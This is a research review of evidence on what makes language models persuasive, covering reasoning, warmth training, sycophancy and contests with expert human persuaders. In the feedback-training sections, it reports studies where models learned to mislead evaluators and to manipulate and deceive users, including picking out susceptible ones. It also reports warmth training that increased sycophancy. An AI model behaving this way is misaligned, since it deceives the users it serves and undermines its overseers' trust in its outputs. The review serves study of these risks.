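The judge convicts all 60, despite knowing exactly how the test works. The prosecutor has doubled the number of convictions by revealing only part of the truth, without making a false statement. Finding the best rule is a reasoning problem, so a stronger reasoner should be better at it.

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* turns this theory into games between models. The sender argues for a claim, and the receiver states its position on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support) after one message or three rounds. The sender's gain is the change in that position. The games follow the theory only loosely, because the sender writes ordinary arguments and nothing forces the receiver to update correctly. The 45 people who reviewed transcripts generally found the receiver's changes of position reasonable,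 but they were not the targets of the persuasion themselves.

With Llama-3.1-8B as the receiver, the average gains were as follows.

| Sender | One message | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |

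The paper describes this as an improvement with model size, but Llama-3.3-70B barely beat a Llama model about a ninth its size. The best sender, DeepSeek-R1, had extensive reasoning training, and its lead over GPT-4o grew from 0.17 points with one message to 0.65 with three rounds. A model that plans ahead should benefit from extra rounds. However, R1 differs from GPT-4o in much more than reasoning training. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's initial training, would be a fairer comparison, but it was not among the senders.

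The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train a small sender, Llama-3.2-3B, rewarding it for moving the receiver towards the claim. Its gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38, which is close to Llama-3.3-70B's result but less than a third of R1's. The training also helped against receivers the model had not practised on, though only slightly against Qwen2.5-7B. Like the similar training of two Qwen3 models, this is mild evidence that training can improve persuasive skill alone. Testing the model's general ability before and after training would make this evidence stronger.

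The choice of receiver affected the sender's gain more than training did. The untrained 3-billion-parameter sender gained 1.34 points against Mistral-7B, slightly more than DeepSeek-R1 gained against Llama-3.1-8B. A score from a game like this therefore depends on the receiver as well as the sender.

### Finding out what the target wants

Choosing what to disclose is harder if the persuader doesn't know what the target already knows or wants. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game called MindGames to test whether a persuader can find this out and use it. The paper calls this ability planning theory of mind, to distinguish it from the ability to answer questions about characters in a story.

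The persuader tries to get the target to choose a particular one of three proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI, the speed of its development and public trust in it. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target doesn't know four of them. Revealing the right two makes the target choose the persuader's proposal, but revealing all four makes it choose a different one. The target is a simple program that answers questions truthfully, volunteers nothing and picks whichever proposal looks best given what it knows.

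The persuader can see what the target knows and values in the "revealed" version, but has to ask in the "hidden" version. The researchers compared models with 124 people. A follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), tested o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model, and used human targets instead of a program.

| Target | Persuader | Success, hidden | Success, revealed |
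|---|---|---|---|
| Program | People | 29% | 22% |
| Program | o1-preview | 10–20% | 78% |
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| People given values to act on | People | 34% | 35% |
| People given values to act on | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with their own values | People | 37% | 54% |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |

(The range for o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model, reflects inconsistent figures in the 2025 paper.)

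Reasoning models did far better than others against the program when they could see the target's knowledge and values. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 70% of the time in the revealed version, compared with 20% or less for GPT-4o and two Llama models. In the hidden version, all the models did about equally badly. This is some of the clearest evidence that reasoning helps with one part of persuasion, working out which facts will change a known target's choice, although the models also differed in other ways.

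The failures in the hidden version came partly from not asking questions. When the researchers changed the game so that the model had to choose on each turn between asking and disclosing, o1-preview succeeded in 16 of 20 games. The models without reasoning training asked more questions but did not improve. So o1-preview could use the answers once it had them, but it didn't reliably ask questions without the forced choice.

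This weakness hardly mattered with human targets. In the hidden games where people acted on assigned values, o3 asked about the target's knowledge or values an average of 0.4 times per game, compared with 1.6 for human persuaders. But it disclosed 4.4 facts per game, compared with their 1.9, and succeeded at least as often as they did. People made persuasion easier by volunteering what they wanted to know. They may also have been willing to go along with the persuader when two options looked equally good, whereas the program always stuck with its first choice. People acting on their own values could also be persuaded to care about different things.

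Moore and colleagues conclude that planning theory of mind and persuasion can occur separately. o3 persuaded people without showing planning theory of mind, which is good evidence that a model can persuade without it. The evidence about general reasoning is weaker, because o3 reasons well and the follow-up did not compare it with a model that lacked reasoning training. Some of the samples were also very small. The 94% in the table comes from only 18 games, partly because the researchers excluded more than half the games in that experiment, in which the target's first choice did not match their stated values.

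The success of o3's fact-heavy approach is consistent with the large political trials, in which higher claim density was associated with greater persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) likewise attributes the models' advantage to giving more information faster.

Thinking does not reliably help models understand people. *PerSo* (2026) tests how well models recognise emotions, beliefs and intentions in persuasion scenarios. Turning on thinking in the largest Qwen3.5 model tested raised accuracy on emotions from 41.0% to 48.8%, but accuracy on intentions fell slightly in all three model sizes.

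### The missing trial with human targets

In an early experiment, OpenAI compared models with and without reasoning training. The models replied to posts from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. Human raters compared the models' replies with human-written ones. GPT-4o and OpenAI's first reasoning models reached similar percentiles relative to the human replies, although the reasoning models were much better at mathematics and programming.

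This is suggestive, but percentiles can hide differences among models whose replies already beat most human ones. The raters also judged how persuasive a reply seemed, rather than whether it changed their own minds, and nobody on the forum had to respond to the models.

The closest evidence on newer models comes from Chen, Kalla and Le's *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In its second experiment, in November 2025, four models tried to persuade people who held the opposing view on immigration or the minimum wage. Compared with a control group, Claude Sonnet 4.5 increased the share of people on the side it argued for by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8.

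Grok 4 came last despite a reported score of 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge and reasoning. That was about twice the score of o3, released three months earlier. The combined figures have wide margins of error, but on the minimum wage alone Grok 4 trailed Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 6 points, give or take about 4. The paper nevertheless attributes the models' greater persuasiveness to recent gains in general capability. That could be true of the whole generation of models even if exam scores don't predict which of them is the most persuasive.

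Instructions had an even larger effect than the choice of model. GPT-5 raised support by 20.4 points when told just to persuade, and by 11.0 points when told to rely on information. The instruction to rely on information appeared to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 more persuasive. No one could have predicted from a GPT-5 benchmark score which of its two results a user would get.

No published trial with human targets appears to have switched a persuader's thinking on and off or compared levels of reasoning effort. Such a trial would be the most direct test of whether reasoning makes a model more persuasive, so this is a large gap in the evidence. Tests without human targets can't fill it, because the MindGames results changed completely when people replaced the program as the targets.

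In a fairly simple trial, researchers would randomly assign people to talk with the same model with thinking off, at low effort or at high effort. The model would try to persuade them without ever showing its reasoning. Some conversations should hold the length of replies and the delay before them constant, to isolate the quality of the arguments. Others should let both vary, since a model that thinks before replying may present fewer facts in the time available, and that reduction would be part of the effect in ordinary use. The researchers would also need to confirm that thinking raised the model's scores on difficult reasoning tests.

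The number of people needed depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\delta$ points between two groups, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

people, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their ratings. With a standard deviation of 24 points, detecting a 2-point difference, slightly less than the reward model added to the Llama models, would take about 2,260 people per group. Adjusting for people's opinions at the start would reduce this to about 810 if starting and final ratings correlate at 0.8. Detecting a 1-point difference would take four times as many, which is still fewer than the largest persuasion trials have already recruited.

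## Training for warmth and rapport

Reasoning training rewards correct answers, but much of the rest of post-training rewards answers that people like. People often like friendly and agreeable replies, so this training can make a model warmer. If that also makes users easier to influence, a developer could make the model more persuasive without improving its reasoning, perhaps by accident.

Rapport-oriented training could have four quite different effects:

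- Attachment: the user wants to keep talking to the model and misses it afterwards.
- Trust: the user thinks the model is competent or means well.
- Agreement: the model endorses what the user already believes or has done. Researchers call excessive agreement and flattery sycophancy.
- Persuasion towards a set position: the user moves towards a view that someone chose for the model to argue.

Agreement can work against persuasion, because a model that agrees with someone who opposes a policy is not making the case for that policy.

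### What approval training rewards

In the usual procedure, people read two replies to the same message and pick the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to write replies that score well. (The reward model in the political persuasion trials predicted changes of opinion instead.) The standard assumption is that

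$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. Suppose that two replies are equally accurate, but one is friendlier and scores 0.5 higher for it. People would choose it about 62% of the time. That is a small advantage in one comparison, but it points the same way in thousands of them. When raters can't tell which reply is accurate, friendliness has even more room to decide the matter.

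Models have become more companionable. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking, from 1 to 10, and the average rating rose by about 0.95 points a year. Training models on human approval may explain part of the rise, though some companies also set out to make their models warm.

Training on human feedback can have worse side effects than friendliness. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes training models to answer questions and write programs with an imperfect reward based on human feedback. The models learned to persuade human evaluators even when their output was wrong. The paper also describes training with a perfect reward, given only for correct answers and for programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task,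 these models' explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

This result nearly separates persuasion from correctness in both directions. But convincing an evaluator that an answer is right is a narrow kind of persuasion, and correctness on a single task is not general reasoning ability. The result also provides little evidence about warmth, since a model can make a wrong answer convincing without being friendly.

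In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on simulated user feedback, similar to thumbs-up ratings in a chat product. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good feedback. When only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

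An average would hide this kind of targeting. If a model moved 2% of its users by 40 points and had no effect on the rest, its average effect would be 0.8 points, which most trials are too small to detect. The users were simulated, so the experiment shows what the reward encourages but not how many real people would be susceptible to it.

### Steering a model towards companionship

Neither of these experiments varied warmth by itself. Kirk and colleagues did, using the steering vector that made Llama-3.1-70B friendlier or colder. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, $h$. The researchers added a fixed list of the same length, $v$, at layer 31:

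$$h \rightarrow h + \lambda v$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ controls how relationship-seeking the model is. At 0 the model behaves as usual, at 1 it is most relationship-seeking, and at −1 it is most formal and distant. The trial used $\lambda$ values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

To find $v$, the researchers gathered about 16,000 examples, each with two replies to the same message. The relationship-seeking reply, $r_T$, might joke, express emotion, claim to have had human experiences or show an interest in the friendship. The other reply, $r_O$, avoided all this. Training left the model's own parameters alone and adjusted $v$ to increase

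$$\log\frac{\pi(r_T \mid h+v)}{\pi(r_T \mid h)} - \log\frac{\pi(r_O \mid h+v)}{\pi(r_O \mid h)}$$

where $\pi(r \mid h)$ is the probability that the model gives reply $r$. The first term measures how much adding $v$ favours the friendly reply, and the second measures how much it favours the distant one. The same training also ensured that subtracting $v$ had the opposite effect.

Telling a model to be friendly would have been easier, but users can override such an instruction. When simulated users asked for a different style mid-conversation, models following written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, while strongly steered models shifted by less than 0.25 points.

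The researchers also used 12 benchmarks to check the vector's side effects. Within the range used in the trial, scores on most of them, including tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, stayed within 2–5% of the unsteered model's. Sycophancy changed far more, rising steadily from 36.9% at $\lambda = -1.5$ to 88.6% at $\lambda = 1.5$, although those two settings lie outside the trial's range and lowered the other scores more. So a developer can make a model much warmer and more agreeable while barely changing its reasoning scores.

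### A month with the steered models

Kirk and colleagues recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to discuss either their emotional and personal life or UK policy, with a model that either remembered earlier conversations or did not. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

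The table compares the average of the two relationship-seeking versions with the average of the two relationship-avoiding ones. All ratings were on scales from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| How likeable the model was | +5.4 |
| How engaging it was | +7.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
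| Relying on it for advice and problems | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Seeing it as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, but by the twentieth the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same period, their sadness at the end of the week's conversations grew, and it grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. The researchers describe this as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", a pattern that psychologists know from addiction.

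About 23% of participants came to like their model less but miss it more. Kirk and colleagues estimate that making the model warm rather than cold produces one more such person for every 23 users, or one for every 11 when the conversations are also about emotions. Both estimates depend only on the direction of each person's trend, so they include people whose feelings hardly changed. Participants' sadness also rose mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose access.

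One measure of attachment was whether participants chose to stay at the end, for no extra pay, to say goodbye to the model. Overall, 44% did. On average, the warm and cold versions did not differ significantly on this measure, so the behavioural evidence is weaker than the evidence from ratings.

Engagement, attachment, seeing the model as a friend and interest in future companionship all peaked at a warmth level of $\lambda = 0.5$ and were lower at $\lambda = 1$. The typical model released in 2025 behaved like Llama at about $\lambda = 0.28$, already quite close to the peak.

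The month brought no detectable benefit to well-being. Emotional health differed by no more than about 0.05 standard deviations between warm and cold versions, and the difference in social health was also close to zero. Warm versions left people in a slightly better mood after a conversation, by 2.5 points, but this benefit shrank over the month.

The trial did find one change of belief. People who had talked to a relationship-seeking version for a month rated AI about 5 points more likely to be really conscious than did people who had talked to a relationship-avoiding one. A single session had no significant effect. The model had this influence although nobody had instructed it to argue that it was conscious. But its friendly replies included displays of emotion and claims of experience, which are a kind of evidence, however misleading, so warmth of manner may not have changed the belief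 by itself.

The researchers also collected data on persuasion, which the question of separability needs most. In the political conversations, the model argued for a policy, and participants rated their support before and after. In other sessions, it tried to change people's moral judgements or persuade them to donate part of a bonus to charity. Kirk and colleagues left the moral and charity results to a separate paper, and the published results don't include the ratings of policy support either. The trial therefore establishes that warmth increases attachment, but not whether it makes a model more persuasive.

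### Fine-tuning for warmth

Developers often make a model friendlier by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of the style they want. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, did this with five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations to make them warmer while keeping the same content, then trained each model on the rewritten replies.

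The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on questions with checkable answers. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The average gap was 7.4 points. It grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, and to about 11 when the user suggested a wrong answer.

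Scores on MMLU and on the school arithmetic problems of GSM8K hardly changed, except that Llama-3.1-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The stability of most MMLU scores is slightly puzzling, since MMLU and the medical questions both test knowledge. Ibrahim and colleagues think that warmth training changes the balance between accuracy and other aims in open-ended conversation, but they don't yet know which kinds of question trigger this.

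Fine-tuning of any kind can damage a model, so the researchers also trained some models on cold, blunt versions of the same replies. These cold models had error rates ranging from 3 percentage points higher to 13 points lower than the originals'. The first version of the work, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), included this check for two models, and the published version added GPT-4o.

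Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, attribute these declines to the training conversations rather than the warmth. They fine-tuned three models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, with either the original replies or warm rewrites. The original replies did at least as much harm as the warm ones. Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K fell from 39% to 25% with the original replies but rose to 41% with the warm ones. A DeepSeek-R1 model's score fell from 82% to 55% with the original replies and to 59% with the warm ones.

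Those results are compatible with the earlier ones. Shi and colleagues trained on about ten times as many conversations, which may have done more general damage. Their comparison is also a weak test of whether training makes models more agreeable. Before any fine-tuning, the three models resisted the user's opinion in only 4–6% of answers on the sycophancy test, so they could hardly become more agreeable.

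Shi and colleagues also built a smaller set of 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. Warm training on this set changed GSM8K scores by at most 4 points, but scores on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure fell by 23, 9 and 13 points in the three models. When the tone varied to suit the task, the same scores fell by 8 points, rose by 20 and fell by 6. Warmth in every reply therefore seems to reduce honesty somewhat, even when the training data resemble the tests.

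The two groups disagree about how much of the harm comes from warmth, but both sets of results show that fine-tuning can make a model friendlier and less truthful while its mathematics score stays about the same. This is causal evidence that a social behaviour can be separated from reasoning, and it is as direct as any in language model research. None of these tests measured whether anyone changed their mind, so they don't yet show that persuasion can be separated from reasoning.

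### What agreement does to people

Most trials with human participants have tested sycophantic replies without training a model to produce them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by measuring how common such replies are. They gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing cases where the forum had decided that the poster did. On average, the models endorsed the poster's behaviour 51% of the time.

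They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Sycophancy made people more convinced that they were in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the real ones. It also made them less willing to apologise or put things right, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. Participants nevertheless trusted the sycophantic models more and were more inclined to use them again, so approval training would reward sycophancy.

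One of the experiments varied agreement and warmth separately. Each of the 804 participants read a reply that either took their side or did not, written in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. Taking their side had a large effect on how right they felt, but style had no significant effect, alone or in combination with agreement.

Sycophancy changed people's judgement here only by strengthening a view that favoured them. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) suggests how this differs from ordinary persuasion. Talking to a standard chatbot made people lean less towards whichever side they favoured, while talking to a more sycophantic one left their leanings about the same but made them more certain. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) also cites earlier work by Rathje and colleagues in which sycophantic models increased people's confidence.

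An agreeable model could therefore help someone harden opinions that people already hold. It would be much less useful for winning over opponents, which is what most persuasion trials measure. Making a model more sycophantic might well reduce its persuasive effect in such a trial.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divides sycophancy into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Users rated high- and low-sycophancy chatbots 2.2 standard deviations apart on uncritical agreement and 1.9 apart on obsequiousness, but only 0.5 apart on excitement. Results for sycophantic chatbots therefore mostly reflect agreement and obsequiousness, and may not apply to a model that is cheerful but frank.

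### Warmth in an argument

To test whether warmth helps a model argue for a set position, researchers have to keep the arguments the same and vary the manner. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) did this with 407 British participants, using a scenario about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Participants read an expert assessment of the risks, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and then talked to GPT-5.4, which used the same prepared counterarguments with everyone. The warm version added greetings, praise for the question and emojis. Some versions also explained the arguments in terms of the participant's job or hobbies.

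Without the personal references, the warm version was 7.2 points less persuasive than the neutral one. With them, warmth appeared to help by about 4 points (−7.2 + 11.3). If both kinds of conversation count equally, the average effect of warmth is around −1.5 points, which is close to zero.

The individual figures are uncertain because the sample was only large enough to reliably detect warmth effects of about 9.5 points or more, and small studies that reach significance tend to overstate the effect. Warmth was also no longer significant by itself after controlling for the length and readability of the replies, although these partly result from the change of style. The result is better evidence that warmth doesn't help much than that it does harm.

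Among participants who had first approved the experts' budget, 54–60% rejected it after the conversation. Warmth had no detectable effect on this share and did not significantly raise trust. Participants who rated the model as more competent moved further from the experts, while those who felt more emotional trust in it moved less far, with the other kind of trust held constant in each case. Participants gave these ratings after changing their minds, so persuasion may have caused the ratings rather than the reverse.

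Similar doubts apply when people rate a persuader they have just met. In a trial against professional canvassers, people rated Hackenburg and colleagues' AI higher than the canvassers on every donation-related quality measured. But someone who has just decided to give money may think better of whoever asked for it.

Likeability doesn't seem to be enough to change someone's mind. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed some moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements and others with a control chatbot. Only the first changed their judgements, and the change was larger two weeks later. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. The difference must come from the first chatbot's arguments, though likeability might still have made them more effective.

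A less appealing manner may work better for some purposes. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) reports that people trusted pessimistic chatbots less but tended to donate more to the charity the chatbots represented. Individuals who trusted the chatbot more still gave more, but only the comparison between chatbots shows how a change of manner affects donations.

Some evidence also suggests that rapport helps persuasion. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes conversations about healthy eating in which participants saw a second chatbot yield to persuasion. Attitudes changed most when the conversation also included an icebreaker. But the setting is unusual, and an icebreaker before a group conversation is different from training a model to be warm.

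In the large political trials, too, concentrating on facts worked better than first drawing out people's views, a standard way of building rapport. Facts may not have the same advantage when the goal is to get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) finds that giving information changes attitudes but does not explain changes in behaviour such as signing a petition. Something else must cause those changes, possibly rapport.

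All these persuasion experiments are also short. A few emojis in a ten-minute conversation with a stranger do little to reproduce the rapport someone might have with a companion they have talked to every day for a month. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, some effects, such as greater interest in future companionship, appeared only after repeated contact. Once a relationship exists, rapport might make each argument more effective, or it might leave each argument as effective as before and simply bring people back to hear more of them.

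## Trials against expert human persuaders

Experienced canvassers and debaters know their facts, plan their arguments and can put people at ease. Comparing models with them helps show what makes a model persuasive, especially when researchers remove an advantage that models have over people.

### Early comparisons

In studies up to early 2025, language models and people were about equally persuasive on average. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* combines 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The models led by a Hedges' g of 0.02 (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09), where g is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If ratings have a standard deviation of 24 points, that is a lead of about half a point, with an interval from about 1 point behind to 2 points ahead.

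Seven of the estimates in the average came from single written messages rather than conversations, and the newest model tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. About three-quarters of the variation among the estimates reflected real differences between studies rather than chance, so the average finding of parity doesn't describe any particular model very well.

One of the seven studies paid human persuaders for success. In its expanded version, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Most of them chatted with a persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, so they had a reason to resist bad advice.

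Participants chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. The gap was wider for wrong answers (45.7% against 35.4%) than for right ones (88.6% against 85.1%). Claude's lead was about 13 points on the first question but shrank by roughly a point per question, mainly because participants became harder to mislead. Human persuaders' success stayed level. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 did not differ significantly from the earlier human persuaders overall, though it was better at arguing for wrong answers.

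### Debaters, canvassers and tournament winners

The human persuaders in that quiz had money at stake but no particular expertise. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues looked for the best human persuaders they could find. In four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, a model or a human tried to persuade 6,923 people over 18,978 conversations.

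In the first three experiments, these participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policies, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. They then had a text conversation with a persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated the policy again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic. The persuading models were instructed to focus on information, the strategy that had worked best in the earlier political trials.

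One group of persuaders came from a four-round tournament in which 1,154 ordinary people held 9,475 conversations and roughly the top 10% qualified. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policies that everyone argued for and were paid for about eight hours of research. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations.

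| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Every group except the random laypeople could win prizes of up to £1,000. The models led on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the human's group.

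Eight hours of coaching were meant to teach 43 of the debaters to do what the models did. They practised against the AI, studied which of their own conversations had worked, and looked up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their effect rose by 1.0 point, but the interval runs from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive.

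In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 also raised more money than human canvassers. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with a control conversation, canvassers increased the average donation by 6.4 pence and Claude by 17.2 pence, a difference of 10.8 pence (interval 6.4 to 15.1). Claude persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave donated more.

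The leads in the table are based on what people thought just after a conversation, which may be very different from what they think at the next election.

### Slowing the models down

Debaters in the first experiment took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. To find out how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI that had to roughly match the debaters' length and speed, with replies averaging 51 words and arriving after a delay of about 92 seconds.

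The delay was easy to impose, but models are bad at hitting a word limit. The researchers therefore adjusted the requested length every day. If $\bar{E}$ is the debaters' average length, $\bar{M}_t$ the model's average so far and $p_t$ the share of the planned data already collected, the next day's requested length was

$$\ell_t = \frac{\bar{E} - p_t\,\bar{M}_t}{1 - p_t}$$

If a model had averaged 60 words over the first 40% of the data, the formula would set a target of (51 − 0.4 × 60)/0.6 = 45 words for the remaining 60%, to bring the final average to 51.

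With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted AI beat the slowed version by 4.2 points. Conversations with the two versions had almost the same number of turns, so the unrestricted AI did not win by keeping people talking longer.

Random assignment makes this good causal evidence that speed and length matter, but it doesn't show which of their consequences matters. The slowed AI made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, but people also had to wait a minute and a half for each reply. Their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by 6 to 7. The larger drops for arguments and learning suggest that information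 was the main loss, though boredom may have contributed.

Fast output explains why models beat champions, but not why a slow, terse model argues about as well as a champion. The slowed AI's effect was about 9.7 points, the same as the coached debaters', compared with 4.7 for random laypeople. The laypeople's conversations came from different experiments, so the comparison is rough, but the AI seems to keep about half of its lead over ordinary people even at human length and speed.

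### Does the number of claims explain the effect?

The earlier political trials had linked claim density to persuasion, and the link was even closer in the contests with humans. Across the human and AI conditions of the first two experiments, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect ($R^2 = 0.89$). Once Hackenburg and colleagues controlled for the number of claims, the difference between humans and AI was no longer statistically significant.

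These correlations are calculated from a small number of averages. The correlation for human persuaders alone was also 0.89, but it came from only four groups, so the 95% interval for the underlying correlation runs from about −0.2 to almost 1. The groups also differed in pay, practice, preparation and probably education, any of which could raise both the number of claims and their quality.

The coached debaters are a problem for a simple claim-counting account. Going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings, and it came with a gain of 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points per doubling. The debaters' increase of 54% amounted to about 1.6 extra claims, which implies that they made around 4.6 per conversation after coaching. On this reckoning, they should have trailed the slowed AI, with its 12 claims, by

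$$2.6 \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{12}{4.6}\right) \approx 3.6 \text{ points}$$

Instead they tied. Each of the debaters' claims seems to have been more persuasive, perhaps because the debaters chose better claims or connected them more closely to what the other person had said. Alternatively, 12 claims may be harder to absorb in short messages than in messages with room for explanation.

The count of claims includes inaccurate ones. Some of the models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. People have little chance to check facts during a 14-minute conversation, so a false claim that seems relevant and believable might still persuade them.

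Confident wording was another possible explanation for Claude's lead in the quiz study. Liu and colleagues used mediation analysis to test whether features of the text differed between persuaders and also predicted their success. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with about 14 for humans, and used more emphatic words like "completely" and "totally". When the researchers considered several features together, only emphatic words had a statistically significant role, accounting for 1.4 points of Claude's lead. The estimate for word count was larger, at 4.8 points, but its interval included zero.

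So the quiz doesn't really count against the importance of output volume. It also isn't strong evidence that confident wording persuades, because DeepSeek v3 used the emphatic words more often than Claude and was less persuasive. The task is different too, since a quiz taker who is unsure between two answers may reasonably treat confidence as a sign of knowledge, whereas someone with a settled view on immigration probably won't.

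GPT-5's results in the trials by Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) suggest that more information doesn't make every model more persuasive. An experiment that varied only the number of claims, while keeping the length and speed of replies fixed, would provide stronger evidence than another correlation.

### Output, knowledge and reasoning

These results can be read as evidence that persuasive skill is separable from reasoning. Typing speed is neither reasoning nor social insight, and writing 294 words instead of 51 doesn't make a model a better reasoner. If most of the advantage over experts comes from writing faster and at greater length, then beating world-champion debaters is weak evidence of how well a model reasons. A developer could also change the advantage by changing the default length of replies, without affecting the model's ability to reason.

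The results for the human groups fit this reading. Competitive debate rewards quick reasoning about arguments, and the debaters had also done hours of research. Before coaching, they beat the tournament winners by only about a point, within the margin of error. Either strong reasoning adds little to persuasion in a text chat, or the debaters typed too slowly to use it.

On the other reading, speed helps only a persuader who has something relevant to say. A small, weak model can produce text as fast as a large one, yet the smallest model in the earlier political trials moved opinion by only 1.2 points. Finding three dozen claims that bear on the two-child benefit cap, and on a particular person's objection to abolishing it, takes broad knowledge and some judgement about relevance. Such knowledge improves with initial training, as do scores on most benchmarks. Fitting 12 claims into a few short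 messages, as the slowed AI did, also takes skill in selection and compression, whatever the value of each claim.

The readings are compatible if general ability matters mainly up to a threshold. A model needs enough knowledge to make many relevant claims, but beyond that, its persuasiveness may depend more on how many it makes, which post-training and prompts control. All the AI persuaders in the contests were strong models, so the experiments can't show where such a threshold lies or how sharp it is.

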